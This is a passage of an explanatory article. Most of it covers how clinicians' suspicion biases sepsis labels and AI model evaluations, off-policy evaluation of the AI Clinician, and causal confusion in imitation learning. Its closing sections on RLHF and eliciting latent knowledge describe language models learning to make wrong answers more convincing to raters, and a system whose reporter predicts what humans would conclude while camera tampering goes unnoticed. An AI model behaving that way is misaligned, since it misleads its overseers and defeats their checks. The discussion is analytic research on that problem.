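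Because they had so few patients, Schamoni and colleagues trained their model on pairs of moments. The first moment in each pair was from the 24 hours before a sepsis diagnosis. The second was from a patient without sepsis, or from the same patient more than a day before the diagnosis. The model learned to score the first moment higher. This method produced 800,000 training pairs. The inputs were 42 routine measurements, age, sex and ten long-standing conditions.

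The best model, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.84 four hours before the diagnosis, 0.82 at 12 hours and 0.67 at 24 hours. A simple weighted sum did almost as well. Schamoni and colleagues consider these results comparable to the 0.83 that two earlier groups reported with rule-based labels and far more patients. However, those groups predicted different outcomes at other hospitals. A fairer test would be to train a second model on Sepsis-3 labels for the same 620 patients and score both models against the physicians' diagnoses.

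The steep drop between 12 and 24 hours may come partly from the questionnaire. If a physician records no sepsis at 14:00 on Monday and sepsis at 14:00 on Tuesday, the patient could have become septic at any time in between. A prediction at 10:00 on Tuesday would count as four hours early but might come almost 20 hours after onset.

The weights in the simpler model suggest that it did more than reproduce SOFA. The model raised its risk estimate for low creatinine and high platelet counts, whereas SOFA gives points for high creatinine and low platelet counts. Schamoni and colleagues offer biological explanations for both differences. However, the creatinine weight is hard to interpret by itself because the model also used the ratio of urea to creatinine.

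Asking physicians about every patient each day allows a patient to count as septic without a culture or an antibiotic. But the label still depends on a physician suspecting sepsis, and these physicians were assessing their own patients. If they missed sepsis at the bedside, they would probably record "no sepsis" on the tablet too.

### Judging charts after discharge

In chart adjudication, clinicians who did not treat the patient read the record later and decide whether the patient had sepsis. Researchers testing the IntelliSep blood test at two emergency departments in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, used three stages: a review against objective criteria, a review by clinicians at the hospital, and a final decision by independent physicians. Adjudication is feasible for fairly large groups. *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis* covers 1,222 emergency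 patients whose infection status clinicians had adjudicated.

Reviewers who read the whole chart know how the patient's illness turned out. That helps them decide whether an infection was real, but it makes them poor judges of when a doctor could first have recognised it. They can also review only the patients whom researchers enrolled, and studies of sepsis tests usually enrol people already suspected of having an infection.

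The evaluation of the Sepsis ImmunoScore is limited because it relied on clinicians' orders to select patients. The ImmunoScore is an FDA-authorised tool that combines 22 demographic, clinical and laboratory variables to estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. Xi (2026) notes in *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy* that the patients were adults with suspected infection who qualified through a blood-culture order. The AUROC was 0.81 among 698 patients at hospitals that had not contributed to the tool's development. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026) compares the tool with clinical scores in a larger group of 6,027 adults, all of whom also had suspected infection.

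When a study enrolls only patients with a culture order, a model gains nothing from detecting the order, so its AUROC reflects how well it distinguishes among patients already suspected of infection. This is useful to a doctor deciding how worried to be about such a patient. But the study can't test whether the model finds unsuspected sepsis, because it includes no patients whom clinicians didn't already suspect of infection.

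### A stricter rule is still a rule about orders

Another approach is to refine the computed label for patients it often misclassifies. Jin, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Early Detection*, did this for people with severe injuries, which can themselves cause inflammation and organ failure. They selected 1,570 trauma admissions with at least three days on a ventilator from a Boston hospital's public intensive-care database, and labelled 535 as sepsis.

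Their rule requires a blood culture at least 72 hours after admission, at least four days of antibiotics starting within five days of the culture (fewer if the patient dies or leaves), and a rise of 2 points in a modified SOFA score. The score leaves out consciousness, which a head injury can impair without any infection. The rule also excludes antibiotics given as a precaution, and cultures of urine or airway fluid, because hospitals sometimes take those cultures routinely to look for resistant bacteria.

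These changes probably remove many false positives by discarding orders that clinicians placed without suspecting infection, so the label reflects clinicians' suspicions more accurately. A trauma patient whose sepsis nobody recognised is still labelled negative, and no reviewer read the charts to check for such cases.

Jin and colleagues then tried to predict sepsis in the next 24 hours from seven vital signs recorded overnight, when surgery and other procedures disturb the readings less. Only 5% of the nights preceded sepsis. A model trained on general intensive-care patients with ordinary Sepsis-3 labels had an AUROC of 0.50 on the new labels, and one trained on the trauma patients with the new labels reached 0.60. Jin and colleagues attribute the gain to more reliable labels. But the second model was also trained on trauma patients, and its training labels came from the same rule as the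 test labels. Either could explain the difference.

### Measuring everyone alike

It is easier to make a model's inputs independent of clinicians' suspicion than to make its label independent. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) describe what may happen when the inputs depend on suspicion. A doctor who does not suspect sepsis orders no lactate test, so the model has no lactate result and reports a low risk. The doctor is reassured and waits longer. They call this an "awareness deadlock" and point to a published emergency-department model that replaced each missing value with −9,999, which is an impossibly low reading for lactate.

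Their remedy has two versions:

1. Use only what staff record for nearly every patient on arrival. After selecting the most useful inputs, the model had age, sex and seven variables based on vital signs and level of consciousness.
2. Add whether the patient has a major chronic illness, and three yes-or-no questions. Is the patient tired or confused? Had anyone documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived? Does the patient have both a local symptom, such as flank pain, and a general one, such as fever?

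On 499 patients held back from training, the AUROC was 0.77 for the first version and 0.83 for the second. At four hospitals in a later period, it was 0.74 to 0.79 for the first version and 0.78 to 0.83 for the second. Neither version needs a blood test, so both could run while a patient is still in the waiting room.

The second of the three questions makes the label less independent, because it asks whether another clinician suspected an infection. A patient whose family doctor suspected one gets a higher score than an equally ill patient who came in without seeing a doctor first. Reviewers also answered the questions from the triage note and the emergency doctor's first account of the illness, and a doctor who already suspects sepsis is more likely to ask about fever and write down the answer.

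Prasad and colleagues did not change the label, which requires a blood culture and several days of antibiotics. They also enriched their data with likely cases. For the later period, they drew 100 random patients from each hospital and added 100 who had low blood pressure and had received antibiotics. Of the 400 random patients, 16 (4%) had sepsis. At the lower of two thresholds, the version with questions had an average sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 67% and a PPV of 52%. If 4% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 9%.

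They suggest using the simpler version to prompt further tests, such as a lactate test or repeat vital signs within the hour. A hospital that followed these prompts consistently would collect results from some patients nobody was worried about. Over time its records would depend less on clinicians' suspicion, but they would still lack results for patients the model ranked low.

### Estimating the missing labels

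Researchers who cannot obtain labels for untested patients can try to infer them. Chang and Wiens propose a correction that uses expectation–maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between guessing unknown values and refitting a model to the guesses. Let ŷ be the model's estimate of the chance that a patient is ill, and t̂ the estimated chance that clinicians would test a similar patient.

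1. Train a model of illness using only tested patients, whose labels the method trusts.
2. Train a separate model on everyone to predict who gets tested, which gives t̂. It may use group membership, such as race, as well as the clinical data.
3. Keep the recorded label for each tested patient. For each untested patient, replace the recorded "negative" with the illness model's current estimate. Call the resulting value q.
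4. Refit the illness model to everyone by minimising L(q, ŷ) + q × L(recorded label, ŷ × t̂), where L is a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The first term in step 4 keeps the new estimate close to the guess. The second term treats the chance of a positive label as ŷ × t̂, because a positive label requires both illness and a test. Suppose an untested patient's current estimate is 40%. If clinicians test 90% of such patients, the estimate that minimises the penalty for this patient alone is about 30%. If they test only 10%, it is about 39%. The method therefore lowers estimates least where clinicians seldom test, which offsets ordinary training's tendency to underestimate those patients' risk.

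Repeated rounds would push an untested patient's estimate to zero if the model were fit to that patient alone. Tested patients with similar readings prevent this because the same model must also fit their labels. The method therefore needs clinicians to have tested some patients of every kind. It also assumes that the tests are accurate and that nothing outside the recorded data influences both the illness and the decision to test. This second assumption fails if, for example, a doctor orders a culture because of an unrecorded sign of illness.

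Chang and Wiens tested the method on 5,301 intensive-care patients from the Boston database, predicting whether each patient would meet the Sepsis-3 criteria in the eight hours after a three-hour observation period. Because about 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, Chang and Wiens treated the recorded labels as true. They then hid some of the labels by simulating clinicians who decided whom to test by giving various weights to breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. In the main setting, the simulated clinicians tested four patients for each one with sepsis, and tested one racial group 1.5 times as often as the other.

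The median AUROC was 0.620 with the correction, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on all the true labels. The correction therefore recovered most of the performance lost by hiding labels. Three of the alternatives had a smaller performance gap between the racial groups than the correction did, although one of them had an AUROC of 0.342. In a separate experiment on fully simulated data, training only on tested patients gave an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.787 for the correction and 0.657 for treating untested patients as healthy.

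The sepsis experiment shows that the method can correct for labels hidden in a known pattern. But the "true" labels were still Sepsis-3 labels, so a patient whom the real clinicians had overlooked was labeled negative throughout. To find out whether the correction recovers such patients, researchers would need to know who they were. Chang and Wiens acknowledge that the lack of ground truth makes evaluation inherently difficult and call for better datasets.

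### Reviewing the record hour by hour

Yang and colleagues propose a way to build such a dataset. Reviewers see a patient's record as it stood at successive times and decide each time whether the evidence already shows a clinically meaningful departure from the expected course. They do not see later care, the outcome or the model's scores. The decline is taken to have become recognisable between the last "no" and the first "yes". Yang and colleagues analysed no data, so nobody yet knows how well this works. Their only clinical example is recovery from pancreatic surgery.

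Reconstructing the record as it stood at a given time is laborious. If a nurse draws blood at 05:30 and the result appears at 07:10, a reviewer judging the patient at 06:00 must not see the result. Final database values are also unsuitable, because staff may have corrected them later. The bracket also does not show when the disease itself began, since signs such as a rise in creatinine can appear hours or days after kidney function declines.

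A model would have to pass three tests before its developer could claim that it recognises decline before clinicians do:

1. **Is the reference valid?** The criteria must be fixed in advance and have a clinical justification. Reviewers judge a mixture of patients who did and did not go on to have the recorded event. To prevent hindsight, they lock each answer before seeing the next hour, or different reviewers judge different hours. The researchers report how often reviewers disagree.
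2. **Does the model track it?** The model's scores should separate the times after a decline became recognisable from the times before, across all the patients reviewed. Its probabilities should match the observed frequencies, and the researchers should report false alerts per patient-day or a similar unit.
3. **Does the signal come first?** Among patients whose decline clinicians later recognised, the alert should come before the recognition proxy, such as the first order for a lactate test or a culture.

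Suppose a patient is recovering on a ward after a hip operation, and reviewers judge the record at two-hour intervals. At 04:00 the pulse is 96 and the breathing rate is 18, and they answer "no". At 06:00 the pulse is 110, the breathing rate is 24 and a nurse has noted new confusion, and they answer "yes". A doctor orders a lactate test at 09:30 and gives antibiotics at 11:00, and the patient meets the last Sepsis-3 criterion at 14:00. The decline became recognisable between 04:00 and 06:00, so clinicians first acted on it 3.5 to 5.5 hours later. The table shows how the method would classify a first alert at four different times.

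| First alert | Hours before Sepsis-3 criteria | Hours before lactate order | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 11 | 6.5 | Predicts a decline that is not yet recognisable |
| 05:00 | 9 | 4.5 | Uncertain whether the decline was recognisable yet |
| 07:00 | 7 | 2.5 | Recognises the decline before clinicians act |
| 10:00 | 4 | −0.5 | Comes after clinicians have acted |

A conventional evaluation would count all four alerts as early. It measures lead time from the alert to the recorded onset, which combines the time from the alert to clinicians' recognition with the time from recognition to the recorded onset. The 10:00 alert has a lead time of four hours, but it came half an hour after the lactate order, which was placed 4.5 hours before the recorded onset. The whole apparent lead therefore comes from the delay between the order and the label.

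An alert's measured lead time depends on the proxy for recognition. If the proxy is the antibiotic, the 10:00 alert appears to be an hour early. If a nurse wrote "worried about infection?" at 08:30 and the researchers use that note, the lead of the 07:00 alert shrinks from 2.5 hours to 1.5. Yang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to repeat the analysis with other plausible proxies. They also want the model to run silently during the evaluation.

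Patients whose decline clinicians never recognised have no proxy time, so the timing test excludes them. The second test includes them, and it credits the model for a high score after the reviewers' first "yes", whether or not anyone ordered anything. The second test matters more for studying missed sepsis, but the claim that a model is "earlier than clinicians" depends on the timing test.

However, patients can depart from the expected course for reasons other than sepsis. The patient with the hip operation could have a blood clot in the lungs. To test sepsis detection, the criteria would have to cover infection, perhaps including whether the evidence so far would justify taking cultures. This would reintroduce the judgement on which the Mannheim physicians agreed least.

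### Blind spots that reviewers share

Reviewers trained the same way as the treating doctors may miss the same patients. Suppose clinicians at a hospital overlook ten septic patients. Six had readings that would have worried any colleague who looked at them, but the ward was busy. The other four had readings that would have seemed harmless to almost any doctor. Careful reviewers can find the first six but not the other four. If one model flags only those six and another flags all ten, the evaluation will count the second model's four additional correct alerts as false alarms.

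The objection is sound, but it applies to only some of the missed cases. Scheduled review requires someone to give an answer for every patient at every chosen hour, so it can correct for inattention, workload and poor handovers, but not for mistaken beliefs about what sepsis looks like, even if many reviewers agree.

The treating doctors' judgement also affects the evidence that reviewers see. A reviewer assessing a chart as of 10:00 can infer from a lactate order at 09:30 that a colleague was worried. Hiding the orders would solve this problem no better for reviewers than it does for models.

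Later outcomes offer a partial check on shared blind spots. Reviewers must not see these outcomes, but researchers can use them once the reviews are finished. Suppose, among patients the reviewers judged to be doing well, those the model flagged died or returned with a proven infection much more often than those it did not flag. That would suggest the model had detected something the reviewers could not see. It would not prove that the model had detected sepsis, because frail patients are also more likely to die or return.

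### What a review costs

If two reviewers judged 1,000 hospital stays every hour for one day, they would make 48,000 judgements. At a minute each, that is 800 hours of skilled work, and perhaps 30 of the patients would have sepsis. Judging every four hours would cut the work to a quarter, but the moment of decline would be known only to within four hours, and more alerts would fall inside that window and be impossible to classify. Staff time already limits simpler reviews. Prasad and colleagues set the size of their validation sample by how many people they had available, even though their reviewers read only the first notes on each patient.

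Yang and colleagues suggest using validated rules where possible and limiting manual review to a sample chosen in advance. A hospital could review every stay that a model flagged and a random tenth of the rest, then count each stay in the random sample ten times to estimate the totals. If the model flagged 115 of 1,000 stays, the hospital would need about 204 reviews instead of 1,000, or 163 hours of work. Reviewing only the flagged stays would take even less time, but it could not reveal any patient whom both the model and the clinicians had missed.

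Such patients are rare, so a small sample could miss all of them. If there were ten among the 885 unflagged stays, a random tenth would contain none about 35% of the time, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that nobody had been overlooked. To reduce that risk to 5%, the hospital would have to review about a quarter of the unflagged stays, bringing the total to roughly 275 hours.

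## Learning from recorded actions: sepsis treatment policies and imitation learning

Once doctors recognise sepsis, they decide how much fluid to give through a vein and when to start vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure. Researchers have trained models to recommend doses of both, using records of what doctors gave and whether the patients survived. Scoring a model by survival avoids part of the labelling problem, but clinicians' judgement still affects the treatment data, because doctors give more to the patients who worry them most.

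### Valuing a policy that nobody followed

In reinforcement learning, a program normally learns by trial and error, which would be unethical with septic patients. Researchers therefore use past records. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the method with sepsis as their example. It needs three ingredients:

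- **States** summarise a patient's condition at a given time. They divided each stay into four-hour windows and sorted the measurements from each window into one of 750 clusters of similar readings.
- **Actions** are the available treatments. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 combinations.
- **Rewards** measure success. The program receives nothing until the end of the record, then a positive reward if the patient survived and a negative one if the patient died.

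A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and its value is the average reward if patients were treated according to it. If the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, a policy under which a share m of patients die has a value of 100(1 − 2m), ignoring the usual discount for later rewards. For example, 20% mortality gives a value of 60.

Estimating this value from patients whom doctors treated in their own way is called off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to follow the new policy. Each patient's weight is a product over all the windows in the stay:

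w = ∏ P(new policy picks the action given) / P(clinicians pick the action given)

If the new policy recommends one action per state, a patient's weight is zero whenever the doctor's action differs from the recommended one in any window. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, a patient with three windows has a 1 in 8 chance of matching throughout, and a patient who does match counts eight times. A patient with 13 windows has only a 1 in 8,192 chance, so the estimate depends on a few patients with short stays.

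Gottesman and colleagues found that, of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston, using four-hour windows, 750 states and 25 actions, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US hospitals. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time at the test hospitals, where patients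 received them 17% of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the estimated value of the system's policy was reliably higher than that of the doctors' decisions, with medians of 84.5 and 56.9 at the test hospitals. They also claimed that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had matched the system's recommendations. Imperial College London announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

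The estimate implies a very large benefit. By the formula above, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, or lower with discounting, but 16.4% of the patients at the test hospitals died in hospital. Changing fluid and vasopressor doses would have had to prevent about half of those deaths.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out that a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone also scored better than the doctors in most of the original paper's 500 repetitions. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) reports that other studies of sepsis treatment got the same result with the evaluation methods they used to justify their learned policies.

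In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, for example, 40 are mildly ill and receive neither treatment, and two of them die (5%). The other 60 are severely ill and receive treatment, and 18 of them die (30%). Mortality under the doctors' policy is therefore 20%, for a value of 60. An evaluation of the no-treatment policy can use only the 40 untreated patients, so it estimates a mortality of 5% and a value of 90. Every severely ill patient in the records was treated, so there is no evidence of what withholding treatment would do to such patients.

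In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave the same explanation for the no-treatment result. They argued that this bias could not explain their own policy's score, because the policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out a simple preference for leaving patients untreated, but a subtler selection effect remains possible. The evaluation counts patients only to the extent that their doctors' choices matched the policy, and doctors may have chosen the recommended dose for patients who looked better than others in the same state.

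In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which they offer as reassurance that the system avoids strange advice. In the other 237 states, doctors chose that action 5% of the time or less, and a policy that doctors seldom followed is hard to evaluate from their records. The researchers add that when simulated patients were treated the way doctors had treated real ones, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. This shows that the simulation reproduces the care patients received, which is a much easier test than predicting the effect of different care.

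The second claim, that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations, is weaker evidence than it appears. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph of mortality against the gap between actual and recommended dose for three policies: a learned one, one that picked doses at random and one that never treated. All three graphs had the same shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. In the example with 100 patients, those who "followed" the no-treatment policy have a mortality of 5% and the others 30%, because doctors give larger doses to sicker people. Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who all co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, also co-wrote this warning, which appeared five months earlier.

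Jeter and colleagues also complained that the evaluation doesn't properly assess a policy on hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. A policy that would have treated the patient differently gets almost no weight for that patient, so it isn't penalized. Their own version of the system recommended no treatment during hours when one patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. As Komorowski and colleagues objected, that example is poor evidence about the original system, because it concerned a single patient and a different model trained only on people who had received both treatments.

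Learned policies are also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering step on the same data with 100 clusters and different random starting points, and the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* found that changing the inputs, window length, reward or random seed could significantly change a learned sepsis policy. Some of these policies may be equally good, but a doctor could hardly treat any one of them as optimal.

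Komorowski and colleagues fairly describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. The labelling problem recurs in their reply, though. To estimate how common sepsis was, they counted about 900,000 intensive-care patients as free of it because those patients had received no antibiotics or had no sample sent for culture. This matters less for a dosing model than for an alert, because doctors use a dosing model only after they have recognised sepsis.

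The more recent OVISS study addressed a narrower question by training a model to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to norepinephrine. Starting vasopressin earlier, as the learned rule advised, was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the result supports earlier vasopressin but does not show that reinforcement learning makes such decisions better than clinicians. One advantage of such a narrow rule is that researchers can test it in an ordinary randomised trial.

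### Blood pressure from after the dose

Dividing a stay into four-hour windows can also hide why a treatment was given, because doctors can respond to a fall in blood pressure within minutes. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure, which doctors try to keep at 65 mm Hg or more, is 68 at noon, 60 at 12:15, and 52 at 12:30 and 12:45. A doctor starts norepinephrine at 12:45, and from 13:00 every reading is 72. The average of the 16 readings between noon and 16:00 is 68.5. If the developer pairs that average with the treatment given in the same window, the doctor appears to have given norepinephrine to a patient with normal blood pressure.

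Jeter and colleagues warned that the AI Clinician could learn this lesson. The blood pressure is normal because of the drug, but the model's input presents it as the condition that led the doctor to prescribe the drug. In live use, a model making a recommendation at noon would not have readings taken after noon.

In the 2026 *npj Digital Medicine* paper *Off by a beat*, Shengpu Tang of Emory University, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo examined such timing errors in sepsis treatment models. The natural fix is to move the states back by one step, so that the treatment given between noon and 16:00 is paired with measurements taken before noon. This keeps the effects of a dose out of the information used to choose it.

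The repair isn't enough for the patient above, however. The patient's blood pressure was still normal before noon, so the corrected record also shows norepinephrine following normal readings. The fall that prompted the doctor to act happened inside the window and is missing from the state. Only shorter windows would capture it, but a stay with four times as many decisions gives doctors and the policy four times as many chances to disagree, which leaves fewer patients for importance sampling.

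Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours. They note that most studies of sepsis treatment have used four hours, a choice that Komorowski and colleagues concede is "quite coarse". Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best overall performance and stability under one way of modelling the doctors' behaviour, but no length was best in every set-up. A four-hour window does not by itself put later readings in the wrong place, so the number of studies that use one does not show how many have the timing error.

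Ordinary evaluation may miss such problems. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that forcing irregular decisions into a fixed schedule can produce policies that adapt poorly when decisions come at other times. Standard tests on past records could not detect this if the researchers had divided the test records by the same schedule. Likewise, a policy that depends on the misplaced blood pressure will look sound if the test data contain the same error.

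### The brake light

Research on self-driving cars shows more clearly what goes wrong when a model receives the effect of a decision as an input. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, without any reward. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a thought experiment with two networks trained on the same recordings of a human driver. Model A receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while Model B receives images of only the road.

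Both models predict the driver's actions well in the recordings. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians, but model A has learned to brake when the light is on. Since the light comes on only after someone brakes, nothing triggers model A to start braking, and the extra information makes it drive worse than model B.

The brake light is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a hopping robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained one network with the expert's previous action included in its input, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. They trained an identical network on the same demonstrations without that information.

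All the networks predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they performed the tasks themselves, those given the previous action as an input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored worse. Because the researchers had added the misleading input themselves, they could be confident about what caused the difference.

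As evidence from driving, they reproduced Wang and colleagues' results from the realistic streets of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one of the two networks received its car's recent positions as input.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

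The network with the history predicted the recordings better than the network without it, but covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions. The number of collisions varied a lot, with a spread of 5.72 for the network with the history and 2.55 for the one without. The comparison also does not isolate the cause as the simulated tasks do, because a history reveals more than the previous action. It does show that adding a natural and apparently useful input can improve a network's test score while making it drive worse.

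### Finding out what the expert responds to

De Haan and colleagues proposed a two-stage remedy. They first train a single network to act on any subset of its inputs, by hiding a random selection at each training step and giving the network a list of which ones are hidden. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, and each subset is a different hypothesis about which inputs the expert responds to.

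They then test the guesses by intervening. The program can try different subsets in the task and record the total reward for each attempt, or it can collect the situations where the subsets lead to the most disagreement and ask the expert what to do. In both cases a simple regression estimates how much each input helps or hurts, so the program doesn't need to try every subset.

Trying out the subsets brought performance on MountainCar and Hopper close to that of networks without the misleading input after only tens of attempts, and it also helped in all three Atari games. Asking the expert worked on MountainCar and Hopper too, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of repeatedly asking an expert about situations the program gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of questions for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper to reach similar rewards. Asking the expert did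 not help in the Atari games, according to the researchers because agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

The method also needs each input to represent a distinct factor. Performance fell when the researchers scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that every number mixed several factors. They acknowledged that they had tested their solution only in simplified settings.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) later narrowed the problem to programs that learn to repeat the previous action. Knowing in advance which input was misleading allowed a simpler method that learned from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) identified misleading inputs by varying a task's starting conditions. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never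 hides an input the expert responds to, and applied it to two simple control tasks.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving programs that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Each failure has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some attribute the failures to misleading inputs, and one group attributes them to covariate shift, in which a program's small errors lead it into situations the recordings do not cover. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a misleading input does no harm until the situation changes, but the first favours removing inputs and the second collecting more varied demonstrations.

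### The antibiotic order as a brake light

In a sepsis alert model, the antibiotic order is like the brake light. A doctor who decides that a patient probably has an infection orders antibiotics, and that order helps make the sepsis label positive. A model with antibiotics among its inputs, such as version 1 of the ESM, can therefore match past records by raising its score after the order, just as model A matches the recordings by braking after the light comes on. If nobody has suspected an infection in a septic patient, there is no order to raise the score.

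The remedy is more complicated for an antibiotic order than for the brake light, because antibiotics treat the patient while a brake light does not slow the car. A developer can cover the dashboard light without losing anything a driver needs. Removing antibiotics from a treatment model's inputs would hide the fact that treatment has begun, which matters for deciding what to do next. That loss is acceptable for an alert meant to find unsuspected cases.

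The larger difference is that model A acts, while an alert model only advises. Model A has replaced the driver, so nobody else will brake. Its own actions determine what it sees next, and its failure becomes obvious on the first drive. Doctors go on ordering antibiotics after the hospital installs an alert model, so the order remains as good a clue as it was in the training data. The model is like a passenger who shouts "brake" each time the brake light comes on, which is nearly always correct but doesn't help the driver. Alerts do influence some later orders, as the SCREEN trial showed, but doctors still make the decision. A live test that would expose model A's failure within minutes could therefore give the alert model an excellent score, unless the evaluators count only predictions made before the order.

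Treatment models fall between the two. The AI Clinician would be an adviser as long as a doctor chose every dose. If a hospital connected such a model directly to an infusion pump, its doses would affect the blood pressure readings it received next. A model that had learned to give norepinephrine at normal pressure could then keep giving it to a patient who no longer needed it, because the drug would keep the pressure normal and each normal reading would lead the model to continue.

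This also limits which remedies can be used in medicine. Trying out different subsets of inputs and counting the rewards worked best in the simulations, but on a ward it would mean experimenting with patients' treatment. Asking experts is feasible, since researchers could show clinicians a record with the later orders hidden and ask what they would do. The answers would show which measurements clinicians respond to, though the physicians in the agreement studies often gave different answers about the same patient.

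## Human ratings as training targets for language models

The AI Clinician and the driving networks learned from what experts did. Developers also train language models on what people think of the models' finished answers, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People compare or grade a sample of answers.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those verdicts, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
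3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

When people choose between two answers, the reward model usually gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Suppose 73% of raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the wrong answer one point higher. The third step then makes the wrong answer more likely, even though every step has worked as designed.

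### What an approval label records

A Sepsis-3 label is positive only if clinicians suspected an infection, so a septic patient whom nobody cultured counts as healthy. Similarly, an approval label marks a faulty answer as wrong only if a rater noticed the error. If F is 1 when an answer contains an error, and N is 1 when the rater notices it, then the recorded error is F × N. This has the same form as Chang and Wiens's label for patients whom doctors may or may not test.

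Human ratings also have a counterpart to care-process signals. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. A reward model can predict approval from these features without checking the facts, much as the driving network predicted braking from the brake light.

A language model writes the answers that raters judge, so training can change how many errors they notice. Training a sepsis model, by contrast, does not change the patients in its records. Suppose a language model answers half of all questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%, or 60%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%. At the original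 approval rates, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 81% to get the same result.

In other respects, the problem is easier to manage than in sepsis. A rater looks at every answer in the sample, while clinicians may never have considered sepsis in a patient who had no culture taken. Researchers can also often find out later whether an answer was correct, by running a program or giving someone a day to check, but they can seldom confirm a missed case of sepsis afterward.

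### Reporting the facts or predicting the rater

A model trained on people's judgments could learn to predict what they would conclude, even when its own calculations contain better information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, takes the current camera image and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the system searches for plans they would approve.

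Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would look fine, although the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations to get the picture right. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training labels, using only scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would fit those labels:

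- A **direct translator** takes what the predictor has computed about the room and puts it into human terms.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan.

In simple scenes, people reach the correct conclusion, so a reporter that tells the truth and one that says what people would conclude give the same answers, and training does not favour either. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to detect, and in those cases nobody can provide a reliable label.

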